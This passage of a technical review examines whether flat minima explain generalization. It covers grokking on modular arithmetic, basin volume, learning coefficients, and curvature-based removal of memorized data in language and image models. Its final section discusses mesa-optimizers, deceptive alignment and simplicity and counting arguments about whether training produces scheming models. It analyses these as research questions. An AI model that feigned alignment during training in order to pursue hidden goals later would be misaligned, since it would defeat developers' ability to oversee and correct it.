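| Both | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 | 1.1 / 5.3 | 759 / 2,192 |

Across all settings, none of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, although they ended at the flattest solutions. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, 99 percent generalized. In this experiment, flatness was not enough to make a network grok, and networks could generalize at much sharper solutions.

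The relative-flatness bound and the top eigenvalue can also disagree. In the one-layer networks, weight decay gave a flatter solution than no regularization by the bound, but a sharper one by the eigenvalue. The runs varied so much that the difference in the bound may be due to chance.

Harwani's preferred measure has the same weakness as the one the paper criticizes. In the two-class example above, multiplying the last-layer weights by 5 lowers the top eigenvalue for that layer from 0.21 to 0.00009. Networks trained without weight decay can keep growing more confident in this way. The paper also reports the top eigenvalue divided by the sum of squared weights, but this doesn't correct for confidence. The scale-invariant measures described earlier multiply curvature by squared weights instead. A fairer test would compare the networks after standardizing their outputs, as Andriushchenko and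 colleagues did.

The networks that failed to grok were not pure lookup tables either. On average they got 26 to 45 percent of the held-out sums right, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. A network that had learned only that $a+b$ equals $b+a$ would score about 30 percent if the held-out sums included reversed training sums. But Harwani reports splitting the sums as unordered pairs, which should keep reversed training sums out of the held-out set. The networks may have learned part of a general rule, but the paper does not examine their weights to check.

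When Harwani combined SAM with weight decay, the networks often grokked sooner. In the one-layer network for addition modulo 97, the average time to grok fell from about 11,200 passes through the training data to about 2,800, a 4-fold speedup. With two layers, the best speedup was 1.6-fold for modulo 97 and 2.0-fold for modulo 113. Since each SAM step needs two gradients, the two-layer networks saved little or no computation.

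Harwani explains the speedup by stability. Near a minimum, SAM behaves roughly like gradient descent with each curvature $h$ replaced by

$$h\,(1+\gamma h)$$

where $\gamma$ grows with SAM's radius. A lookup network can therefore be stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM. According to Harwani, weight decay first shrinks the weights until the lookup network is in this range, and SAM then drives training away from it.

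But the same calculation should apply to the rule network, whose top eigenvalue the paper doesn't give. In the example with 200 training inputs, the rule network's top eigenvalue is 35 times the lookup network's, so SAM would make the rule network unstable first. It is still larger, at 1.44 compared with 0.52, when each network is scaled to minimize its squared weights. The calculation therefore shows why SAM might leave a lookup network but not why it would settle at the rule.

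The final networks also provide no clear evidence that flatness contributed to the speedup. In the fastest one-layer setting for modulo 97, the top eigenvalue ended at 0.73, compared with 0.16 for weight decay alone. SAM also sped up training on small image and language tasks, but Harwani doesn't claim to have isolated the cause there.

### Weight decay as the rival explanation

Weight size might trigger grokking if flatness doesn't. Varma and colleagues argue that a network contains one circuit that memorizes and another that computes the general rule, and that weight decay favors whichever gives confident answers with smaller weights. Once the network fits its training examples, the two circuits give nearly the same loss, so even slight pressure toward smaller weights can shift the network from one to the other. Memorizing requires larger weights as the training set grows, but computing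 the general rule does not.

In Harwani's two networks at a scale of 2, for instance, each additional training example adds 364 to the lookup network's sum of squared weights, while the rule network's sum stays at 49. The rule network's sum is smaller even with a single training example, so the crossover that Varma and colleagues found with small datasets does not occur here. The lookup network's sum is large because each lookup unit needs a large bias to stay off for the other 1,023 inputs. With few examples, a network could memorize them with a smaller sum by fitting only those inputs and giving arbitrary answers elsewhere.

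However, weight decay isn't always necessary. Power and colleagues' transformers grokked without it after nearly a million steps, so some of Harwani's SAM runs might also have generalized with much longer training. Harwani limits the claim about weight size to the optimizers tested, because in another study a different optimizer reached general solutions with much larger weights than in these experiments.

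A role for weight decay is also consistent with the link between short descriptions and generalization, since Hinton and van Camp treated weight decay as a crude way of shortening a message. Harwani's experiments compare weight decay with a method that saves bits by making weights less precise. Of the two, only weight decay led to the general rule in small arithmetic tasks.

### Basins that shrink as networks improve

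In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Raymond Fan, Bryce Sandlund and Lin Myat Ko measured how basin volume depends on the amount of training data. They trained networks of the same shape on different amounts of data, then measured every network's basin using only the smallest training set.

A network trained on 60 images of handwritten digits had a test accuracy of 67.5 percent, and one trained on all 60,000 had 97.7 percent. When the loss was measured on the same 60 images for both, the first network had the larger basin. Its weights could also move farther by most other measures of distance, including the average and the minimum over random directions. The same pattern appeared with photographs and with convolutional networks.

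The flatter of two solutions that fit the same examples can generalize far worse than the sharper one. This is consistent with the coding argument, because listing the 60 labels takes only about 200 bits, far fewer than describing either network. The network that generalizes better also holds information from 59,940 images that are not included in the measured loss.

Training found smaller basins as the training set grew. For the digit network, the largest distance the weights could move along a random direction was proportional to the number of examples to the power −0.18. Ten times as much data reduced this distance by about a third, which corresponds to roughly 0.6 more bits per weight. Fan and colleagues found this power law across three orders of magnitude of image data, but not in modular arithmetic.

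Correctly labeled images also shrank the basins less than mislabeled ones. Adding even about 3 percent more images, all mislabeled, to a training set of 6,000 digits made the basin noticeably smaller, as the coding argument predicts. With the training set held fixed, SAM and smaller batches tended to give larger basins and somewhat better accuracy. The relation between basin volume and accuracy thus depends on what makes the networks different.

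For modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer, following the setup in Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Gromov had worked out weights for the general rule by hand. These weights form waves whose phases line up at the correct answer, much as in Nanda and colleagues' network. Fan and colleagues trained on about a third of the table modulo 97 and extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. The training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly and the basin volume fell steadily. The volume was already falling while test accuracy was flat. Training the digit network for longer changed its volume only slightly.

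The network moved gradually into a narrower region as it generalized. If training had wandered at random until it found a wide basin, volume should have risen at that point. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network is simple even though it isn't flat, and they cite compression experiments in which networks became simpler during grokking. A network can be simple without being flat because basin volume only gives the number of bits for one way of writing the weights, and a code that exploits regular patterns such as waves could need far fewer.

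Fan and colleagues used Huang and Emam's method with 500 random directions, so their volume estimates are probably far too low, and chance in the choice of directions can make a small basin look larger than others. They therefore interpret only differences between networks of the same shape. The order of the volumes stayed the same with 50 directions and with lower loss thresholds. In modular arithmetic, however, the differences between networks trained on different amounts of data were no larger than those between random seeds. The steady fall during a single training run is better evidence than a comparison of separately trained networks.

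Harwani's two networks suggest the opposite order. For small tolerances, the volume of the training-loss basin shrinks as the tolerance to the power 100 around the lookup network and to the power 18 around the rule network. Each exponent is half the number of curved directions, so the rule network has the larger basin when the tolerance is small enough. But a real network that has just fitted its training set does not have to use one unit per example, so the construction may be a poor model of a network at the start of grokking.

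### Learning coefficients during grokking

The learning coefficient, the exponent that describes how fast volume shrinks with the tolerance, could in principle settle this. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, argue that grokking is a move from a solution with a high coefficient to one with a lower coefficient. They derive formulas for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. For modular addition with modulus $p$, a typical solution with $K$ active units has the coefficient

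$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

as long as the network isn't too wide. With $p=97$, each unit adds 145, close to half its 291 weights. A solution that needs fewer distinct units therefore has a lower coefficient.

The formula assumes that the units have no special relations to one another. Cullen and colleagues note that such relations can lower the coefficient further, and the regular waves of the general rule may well create them. Cullen and colleagues also report that estimates of the coefficient during training track when generalization begins.

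Cullen and colleagues' theory shows only which solution a Bayesian learner would favor as the training set grows. Grokking, however, happens with a fixed training set, and they explicitly leave it to experiments to determine when training moves from one solution to the other.

Earlier estimates look less clear. In *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project, the coefficient rose more steeply as the test loss fell. According to a remark in the discussion, the curve did not show where generalization began, and the falling training loss might explain the rise.

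The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the coefficient for addition modulo 53 with $n\beta=2$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. With roughly 1,124 training sums, the theoretical choice $\beta=1/\ln n$ gives $n\beta$ of about 160. At the smaller value, the sampler reaches much higher losses and samples a different part of the landscape, so curves from studies with different settings are hard to compare.

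A falling coefficient wouldn't necessarily contradict the fall in volume that Fan and colleagues measured. With two weights between −1 and 1, the loss $x^2+y^2$ has a coefficient of 1, and the loss $1{,}000{,}000\,x^2$ has a coefficient of ½. At a tolerance of 0.01, the first has a low-loss area of 0.031 and the second has an area of 0.0004. The second area is larger only at tolerances below about 0.0000016. Fan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 for modular arithmetic and repeated the measurements at 0.001, so a network could move to a solution with a lower coefficient and still lose volume by their measure.

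### Whether precise circuits are sharp

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, suggest why general rules might be sharper than lookup tables. A rule made of waves works only if their frequencies and phases fit together, so small changes to the weights can spoil it. A lookup table can store separate answers in very many ways, which would make its region of weight space broad and easy to reach. On this view, grokking is delayed because the general solution is at first too sharp for the optimizer to enter.

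Acharya and Dhakal's account relies on the changing stability limit of Adam-type optimizers. In a network trained on addition modulo 41, the top eigenvalue of the general solution was 721 times the initial limit. As the optimizer's running average of squared gradients grew, its steps became smaller and the limit rose. They argue that this eventually allowed the network to settle at the sharp general solution.

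The figure of 721 is less striking than it sounds because they calculate the initial limit from only the tiny constant that the optimizer adds to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With the common value of $10^{-8}$ and their step size of 0.0001, the limit would be 0.0002, so a top eigenvalue 721 times as large would be only 0.14. The comparison also doesn't show how sharp the lookup solution was at the same loss and confidence.

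They report that random noise of equal strength in all directions did not produce full grokking, although some runs reached 60 to 80 percent accuracy. This makes it less likely that the network finds the rule by random wandering, but it is little evidence of how sharp the rule is. Their claim that the delay disappears for moduli of 67 and above seems specific to their setup, since Harwani's transformers took thousands of passes to grok addition modulo 97 and 113.

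A general rule can have a high top eigenvalue for a simpler reason, which is that its units are shared among many examples. In the example with 200 training inputs, changing one unit affects 50 answers in the rule network but only one in the lookup network. No single answer requires a shared unit to be more precise, but the unit's errors add up over all the examples that use it. The rule network is therefore sharper in its steepest directions, even though its description is shorter because it has fewer units to specify.

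## Memorization and shared mechanisms in large trained networks

In the previous section, the rule network had a high top eigenvalue because many examples shared its units. If large networks work the same way, the curvature averaged over the training set should be high in weight directions that many inputs use and low in those that store single examples. Several studies have found that the loss is unusually curved around memorized examples. This is compatible with the prediction, because the loss on one example can be sharply curved and hardly affect the average.

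### One example and the average over all of them

Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 examples, and the loss on each has a curvature of 1 along a private direction that affects no other example. The Hessian of the whole loss is the average of the 1,000 single-example Hessians, so the whole loss has a curvature of 0.001 along each private direction. If every example's loss also has a curvature of 1 along one shared direction, the whole loss has a curvature of 1 along that direction.

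A memorized example can be much sharper than the rest and still depend on a direction that is flat in the average loss. Suppose its curvature is 100 along its private direction, while an example that depends only on the shared direction has a curvature of 1. Averaged over all examples, the curvature along the private direction is only 0.1, a tenth of that along the shared direction.

This suggests a way to remove memorized data. Suppose ten of the examples are memorized, all the curvatures are 1, and the network has a weight of 1 along each direction. Setting the ten private weights to zero raises the loss by 0.5 on each memorized example but the average loss by only 0.005. Setting the shared weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5 on every example.

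Private directions can still take many bits to describe. For a private direction, the term $nh_i$ in the formula $\sum_i\tfrac12\log_2(nh_i)$ is the curvature of its one example, however large the training set is. At a curvature of 100, each private direction takes 3.3 bits, so 1,000 of them take about 3,300 bits, while the shared direction takes 5 bits.

### Curvature around single examples

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss on a training image curves as the image changes and the weights stay fixed. They compared this with memorization scores published by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who trained thousands of networks to measure how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of its training set. The cosine similarity between the two lists was 0.82 on CIFAR-100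 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean the lists were proportional. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers can also have a high cosine similarity, so these figures are weaker evidence of a relationship than they seem. For unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the similarity would be 0.75, but it is lower when most values are small.

A second test provides better evidence. Garg and colleagues gave 1 to 10 percent of the images wrong labels and trained the network until it had memorized those labels. A randomly chosen mislabeled image then had higher curvature than a randomly chosen correct one 84 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and the share of wrong labels.

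Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, prove that an example's memorization score is at most a multiple of its curvature plus an offset. One term in the offset is about four times the number of training examples, multiplied by the gap between training and test loss. With 50,000 examples and a gap of 1 percent of the maximum loss, this term is about 2,000 times the highest possible score, which is 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Their measurements are more informative. When they grouped images by memorization score, the highest curvature in each group rose roughly in proportion to the score, except at the extremes.

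Curvature does not always identify the memorized examples. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. When a network trained on faces began to copy its training images more often, the average curvature for training images diverged from the average for held-out images. But the curvature for a single image did not predict how often the network copied it.

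All three studies measured curvature with respect to the input, so they don't show which weights store an example or whether different examples use different directions in weight space.

### Removing the flat parts of a language model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights and public training text. They focused on its MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, between the attention steps that combine information across tokens.

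For a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two million. Let $a$ be the inputs to the weight matrix for one token, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC averages the products of the inputs and the products of the gradients separately, here over about 20 million tokens:

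$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top],\qquad F\approx G\otimes A$$

Here $F$ is the part of the Fisher information matrix that belongs to this weight matrix, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $G$ by every entry of $A$. The edit then has three steps:

1. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ and $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$. Each pair gives a component $u_iv_j^\top$ with an approximate curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
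2. Write the weight matrix as a sum of these components, each multiplied by a coefficient $C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$.
3. Keep the most curved components until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero.

If $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and $A$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first makes up 72 percent of the total, so a threshold of 60 percent keeps only that one, while a threshold of 75 percent keeps the first two. The rule doesn't account for the size of the coefficients, although removing a large coefficient raises the loss more than removing a small one with the same curvature.

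Merullo and colleagues applied a threshold of 60 percent to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested the last eight tokens of historical quotations. The table compares their edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples of memorized text which weights to switch off, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into parts and drops the smallest. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

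| | Original | BalancedSubnet | SVD | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation, training passages | 99.9% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Exact recitation, quotations | 99.9% | 60.0% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 23.6 | 22.5 | 22.8 |

A single wrong token can spoil an exact match, but the edited model reproduced only 8.8 percent of the training passages even when Merullo and colleagues accepted continuations that were at least 75 percent correct. The edit also reduced recitation of quotations that they had not used to choose its settings. However, it noticeably worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, or 0.26 more bits per token.

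SVD does not use curvature but did about as well as K-FAC on all three measures. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest parts of a matrix may happen to line up with its most curved directions, but they did not test this directly. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, where the model recited 27.7 percent of them exactly with K-FAC and 39.6 percent with SVD.

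The edited seven-billion-weight model kept some abilities much better than others:

| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

These ranges cover selected benchmarks. In the full results, reasoning was not always so robust. The score for following navigation instructions fell from 70.8 to 62.4 percent, and the score for counting objects fell from 62.4 to 39.6 percent.

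Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10 percent of the training images random labels. Each memorized image also had a true label, so they could check whether the network predicted it once the memorized label was removed. After the edit, the network predicted the wrong training label for 3.5 percent of these images, down from 81.6 percent, and the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. SVD removed the wrong labels equally well but recovered fewer true ones (58.9 percent) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8 percent.

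The image results are the clearest evidence that the curved parts hold shared mechanisms. The network had stored the wrong labels largely in parts that could be removed while it still recognized most of the images. In classifiers trained with more weight decay, the most curved directions also tended to respond more selectively to ordinary images than to memorized ones. This fits the earlier finding that weight decay favors general solutions in small networks, though the result here concerns how a network separates shared from memorized information, not whether it generalizes.

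### Why arithmetic suffers

In one word problem, the original and edited models wrote the same reasoning and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model gave the correct total of 260, but the edited one gave 220. The edit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of such problems, from 67.5 to 44.7 percent, but raised accuracy on logical expressions made of "and", "or" and "not" from 76.4 to 81.2 percent.

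The model may have memorized many sums, or it may have a precise procedure for addition that only a few tokens use. Average curvature can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends on how many tokens depend on a direction. Suppose an addition procedure works for every pair of numbers, but only one token in 100 requires it. If the loss has a curvature of 1 along some direction on those tokens and zero on the others, the average is 0.01, and the edit may remove that direction even though it is part of a general procedure. Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open.

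The results for facts also suggest that frequency matters. Accuracy hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. A fact can be common in the training text without following from a general rule, so a direction with high average curvature may not belong to an algorithm either.

One could test the explanations for arithmetic by computing the curvature on text full of sums. If the model has a general addition procedure, many sums should use the same directions, and those directions should become some of the most curved. If it has memorized the sums separately, each sum's direction should stay flat on average.

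### How far the approximation holds

K-FAC assumes that the inputs to a weight matrix and the gradients at its outputs are independent, which can make rarely used directions look much too flat. Suppose an input and a gradient are both 1 on the same one example in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. The exact average curvature for the weight between them is 0.001, but K-FAC multiplies two separate averages of 0.001 and gets 0.000001. For the addition procedure, used on one token in 100, the same error would turn 0.01 into 0.0001. So K-FAC may exaggerate the difference in curvature between shared mechanisms and rarely used ones, even when the rarely used ones are general.

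Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* by computing the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a small image classifier. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, so the network could fit these images only by memorizing them. In the first layer, keeping about 45 of the most curved directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary images, but the network got fewer than 30 percent of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of images rose together as they kept more directions, so curvature did not separate the two kinds.

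In another experiment, they gave 10 percent of the training images wrong labels. When they computed the Fisher matrix from only the correctly labeled images, the most curved directions favored the correct task. When they included mislabeled images, the separation weakened in a late layer and broke down when they edited all layers together.

This does not fit the simple case in which each memorized example has its own direction with ordinary curvature, because adding such examples would then hardly change the most curved directions. The mislabeled images must either share directions with one another or with ordinary images, or have curvature so high that it still stands out after averaging over the dataset. The second possibility is plausible because the loss has little curvature on ordinary training images that the network classifies confidently. A developer who wants to remove memorized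 data this way may need a clean dataset for measuring the curvature.

Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. When the training set contained few rules, the transformers first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at it as they memorized the training rules. Removing the flat parts of one MLP block recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit to the attention part of that layer only made performance worse.

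Flat directions can also hold new information. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (*CrispEdit*, 2026) changed individual facts in language models while moving the weights only along directions with low curvature on a reference dataset of general abilities. General abilities fell by less than 1 percent on average. In a small image classifier, where they could compute the exact curvature, the K-FAC approximation preserved the old task nearly as well as the exact curvature did.

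Their benchmarks included GSM8K, on which Merullo's edited model lost a third of its accuracy. The two results are compatible, because deleting everything in the flat directions can change the weights much more than adding a few facts does. They suggest that a network may still use its flat directions.

### Wrong answers built on right ones

A lookup solution has separate machinery for each example. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that networks can memorize with less separation between examples. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps, the network gave the correct answer to nearly every sum, even among those it had seen only with wrong answers. It learned the wrong answers only later, and it still added correctly on new sums.

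Even then, the network kept computing the correct answers internally. Du and colleagues applied the network's final output step to the activity in earlier layers. For sums with memorized wrong answers, the second-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about half the time and the memorized one about 10 percent of the time. The last layer gave the memorized digit nearly every time.

For the wrong sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the most influential unit had an activity of 2.07 before memorization and 0.18 afterwards, but its response to most other sums stayed similar. Setting the MLP units' activity back to its values before memorization largely removed the wrong answers and restored perfect accuracy on new sums.

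A second network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require working out who the mentor is. Du and colleagues traced the connections that mattered most for correct answers to new questions and for memorized wrong answers. The connections for correct answers appeared to be a subset of those for memorized ones. When they removed the information about the mentor from the network's internal activity, it became worse at giving both kinds of answer. The effect was smaller for memorized answers, which the network could in principle have stored without identifying the mentor.

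Such a network resembles a rule with a list of exceptions more than a lookup table. This helps explain why the image classifier often returned to the true label when Merullo and colleagues removed its memorized labels. The exceptions still take bits to specify. In the addition task, each wrong answer is a random choice among 5,103 numbers, because every digit has to differ from the correct one. Specifying each answer takes 12.3 bits even given the correct sum, so the 2,000 wrong answers take about 24,600 bits. Reusing the addition machinery lets the network store these answers without losing the rule, but it can't make them compressible, because they are random.

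Du and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on artificial tasks. Memorizing text differs from those tasks because a passage usually has no correct answer for a memorized one to override. Work on larger models suggests that memories interact with the rest of training. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked memorized sequences in the Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Updates from other text often made the models forget sequences that appeared many times in the training data, which the researchers give as the reason these sequences need so many repetitions. If each memory were stored in perfectly private directions, updates from other text would not interfere with it in this way.

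## What flatness implies about learned search

Large networks contain both stored answers and mechanisms that many inputs share. AI safety researchers worry particularly about one kind of shared mechanism, search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimizer*.

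The objective a network learns may differ from the one used to train it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. It would behave the same way in training in either case, but its response to a blue door would depend on which objective it had learned.

### Why a search can be shorter than a list of moves

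Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure toward short descriptions favors mesa-optimizers. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be very complicated when written out case by case. A network that searches for good actions doesn't have to store the policy, only a way of finding it.

Suppose a network must output a path through a single long maze with 1,000 junctions, each with two exits, and a general path-finding program takes 2,000 bits. Listing the turns takes only 1,000 bits, so the list is shorter than the program. With 10,000 junctions, the list takes 10,000 bits and the program still takes 2,000. Strong enough pressure toward short descriptions would then produce a network that can solve every maze, although it trained on only one.

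Learned search shortens a model's description on some tasks but not others. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, and random noise has no pattern for a classifier to compress. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to shorten the description most on tasks where the details vary widely but one high-level strategy works throughout, as in chess and Go.

### Flatness as a substitute for a size limit

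A small network has to compress because a large table won't fit into it. A large network has room for the table, so something else must push it to compress. Hubinger and colleagues mention penalties on the weights and a tendency of networks to fit simple functions even without a penalty. They also point out that deep learning lacks a bottleneck that evolution has, because training sets every weight directly. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, so the brain must have a compact description.

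A preference for flat minima could partly replace this bottleneck. As *Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022) summarizes the reasoning, a network that compresses its training data can store it in fewer weights. More weights are then free to vary without raising the loss, so the solution lies in a broad basin. If training favors broad basins, it favors compression even when the network has weights to spare.

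Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, tried to say which computations produce such basins. For each training input, the *behavioral gradient* lists how fast the network's output changes with each weight. Let $G$ be the matrix of these gradients and $N$ the number of weights. The settings that give the same outputs on all the training inputs form a surface, and a shorter version of the post gives the limit

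$$\text{dimension of the surface}\le N-\mathrm{rank}(G)$$

The rank is the number of linearly independent gradients. When the gradients for several inputs are linearly dependent, fewer directions are curved and the surface can have more dimensions. According to Hebbar, this usually happens because the network has discarded information that distinguishes the inputs. If two inputs produce the same activity in some layer, their gradients are identical for all later layers.

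Harwani's two networks fit this description. The rule network discards eight of the ten input numbers at its first layer and has 36 curved directions, compared with the lookup network's 200. If we add idle units to the rule network until the two are the same size, it has 164 more flat directions than the lookup network.

In Hebbar's own experiments, on networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, neither the dimension of the surface nor the complexity of the circuit predicted well which solution training would find. With more spare weights, training became less likely to find a solution with extra flat directions, yet different runs generalized more similarly. Hebbar had first thought that simple circuits caused flat basins, but came to think the connection was much looser. The post does not settle how information loss relates to the length of the shortest program.

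In the discussion, Rohin Shah says this matters for safety because, if training favors flat basins for their larger size, understanding basins might show which policies training tends to find, including whether they are deceptive. He adds that he had not seen conclusive evidence for the premise.

### From simple goals to deceptive ones

A network is *deceptively aligned* if it does well in training because it is trying to look aligned, so that it can pursue some other goal later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that training would produce such networks by default. One version of his argument is about the order in which a network learns things, and doesn't depend on flatness. The other assumes that training reliably finds the simplest network that fits the data, whatever path training takes.

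Hubinger measures simplicity by how many bits it takes to hit the right model in the space of all models. If that space is weight space, this is the same quantity as the bits needed to specify a basin. He compares three kinds of model that behave perfectly in training:

- an *internally aligned* model, which has the intended goal built in
- a *corrigibly aligned* model, which has a pointer to whatever its developers want
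- a deceptively aligned model, which has some unrelated long-term goal and complies for the sake of that goal

He imagines each as a model of the world, a search procedure and a goal. All three need roughly the same knowledge and the same search procedure, so they differ in the goal. The first description must include the full intended goal, the second must specify its pointer correctly, and the third can use the simplest long-term goal there is. As the intended goal gets more complicated, only the first two descriptions get longer.

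The size of this advantage is unclear, because a deceptive model must also represent the intended goal in order to act as if it had that goal. Suppose the model's knowledge contains a million concepts, including the intended goal. Specifying that concept takes about 20 bits. If any of 1,000 other concepts would do as a long-term goal, specifying one of them takes only about 10 bits. The deceptive model therefore needs about 10 fewer bits, minus whatever additional machinery deception requires. Hubinger thinks it requires little, since the model can infer at run time that it should comply. But the advantage could be much larger if the intended goal is not a ready-made concept. He says it is unclear whether aligned models need 10 more bits than deceptive ones or 10,000 more.

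Current measurements can't settle this. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume for a small language model at about 1.2 billion bits, with an unknown error. The argument also depends on training selecting regions largely by their volume, and Pakman and colleagues' comparisons with random networks show that other factors also affect which regions it selects.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a longer report, defines "simple" more carefully. *Scheming* is roughly deceptive alignment in pursuit of power. He focuses on *parameter simplicity*, meaning how many of the network's weights an algorithm uses, because training has only those weights to work with. He avoids using "simpler" to mean "more probable beforehand", which he thinks confuses the question. Arguments from basin volume come close to doing this, since a region's volume, weighted by the initialization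 distribution, is its probability before training.

### Whether to count functions, goals or weights

Carlsmith's report also discusses a counting argument. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer could have a wide range of goals, so there are "more" schemers for training to find. He puts more weight on a looser version, that there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, though he admits this version is not very principled.

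Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training examples is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

Almost all functions that fit the training pairs give wrong answers on new pairs. By the counting argument, training should therefore nearly always produce a network that fails on new sums, but networks trained on this task do generalize. Weight space does contain bad solutions, so their absence can't explain this. Poisoned networks, like the one Scherlis and Belrose measured, can perform no better than chance on new data yet lie close to the networks that SGD normally finds.

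The parody works against counting functions. In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger answered that one should instead count settings of the weights, or programs. A 100-bit program in a 1,000-bit memory leaves 900 bits free, so $2^{900}$ settings of the memory run it, while only $2^{500}$ run a 500-bit program. By this count, more settings implement a short general rule than a longer program that memorizes, so the argument no longer predicts that networks memorize. In a later exchange under the essay, after the release of GPT-5, one commenter concluded that counting and simplicity amount to the same argument, because a simpler specification leaves more bits that can take any value.

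Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument, saying that a network that has memorized its training set should be simpler than one that generalizes, because it can do something very simple everywhere else, such as always giving the same answer. This parody is weaker because it leaves out the bits needed to store the memorized answers, which a rule for addition doesn't need. Each of the 992 sums takes 14.3 bits, or about 14,200 in total, and the total grows with every further example.

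Their other objections are harder to answer. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short names, then calling schemers simple assumes that they are likely. They also doubt that networks keep a goal in a separate slot, where training could swap one goal for another without changing anything else. A search procedure that works for any goal has to carry information that is useless for the current one. Without a separate slot, one can't compare models by the length of their goals alone. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, based on overall judgment rather than a calculation.

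*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) traces the problem to a paradox of Joseph Bertrand's. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is one third if the two endpoints are random, one half if the chord crosses a random radius at a right angle at a random point, and one quarter if the chord's midpoint is random. Basin volume similarly depends on how the weights are written. Writing a weight as a cube, for example, reduced the number of bits needed to specify it from 3.3 to 1.1.

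For a real network, however, the initialization distribution defines how weights are drawn. In the replies, the post's author agrees that counting in weight space is more reasonable, but doubts that it settles much. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. This effect of the search process corresponds to the second term in Scherlis and Belrose's formula, the factor by which training raises the probability of one region over another, and volume doesn't measure it.

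### Loops that a network has to unroll

The maze argument measures a search by the length of a program, but flatness measures the precision of the weights in a particular network. A program can be short because it contains a loop, which it stores once and runs many times. An ordinary network has separate weights in each layer, so if it performs one step of the search per layer, it must store the machinery for that step again in every layer.

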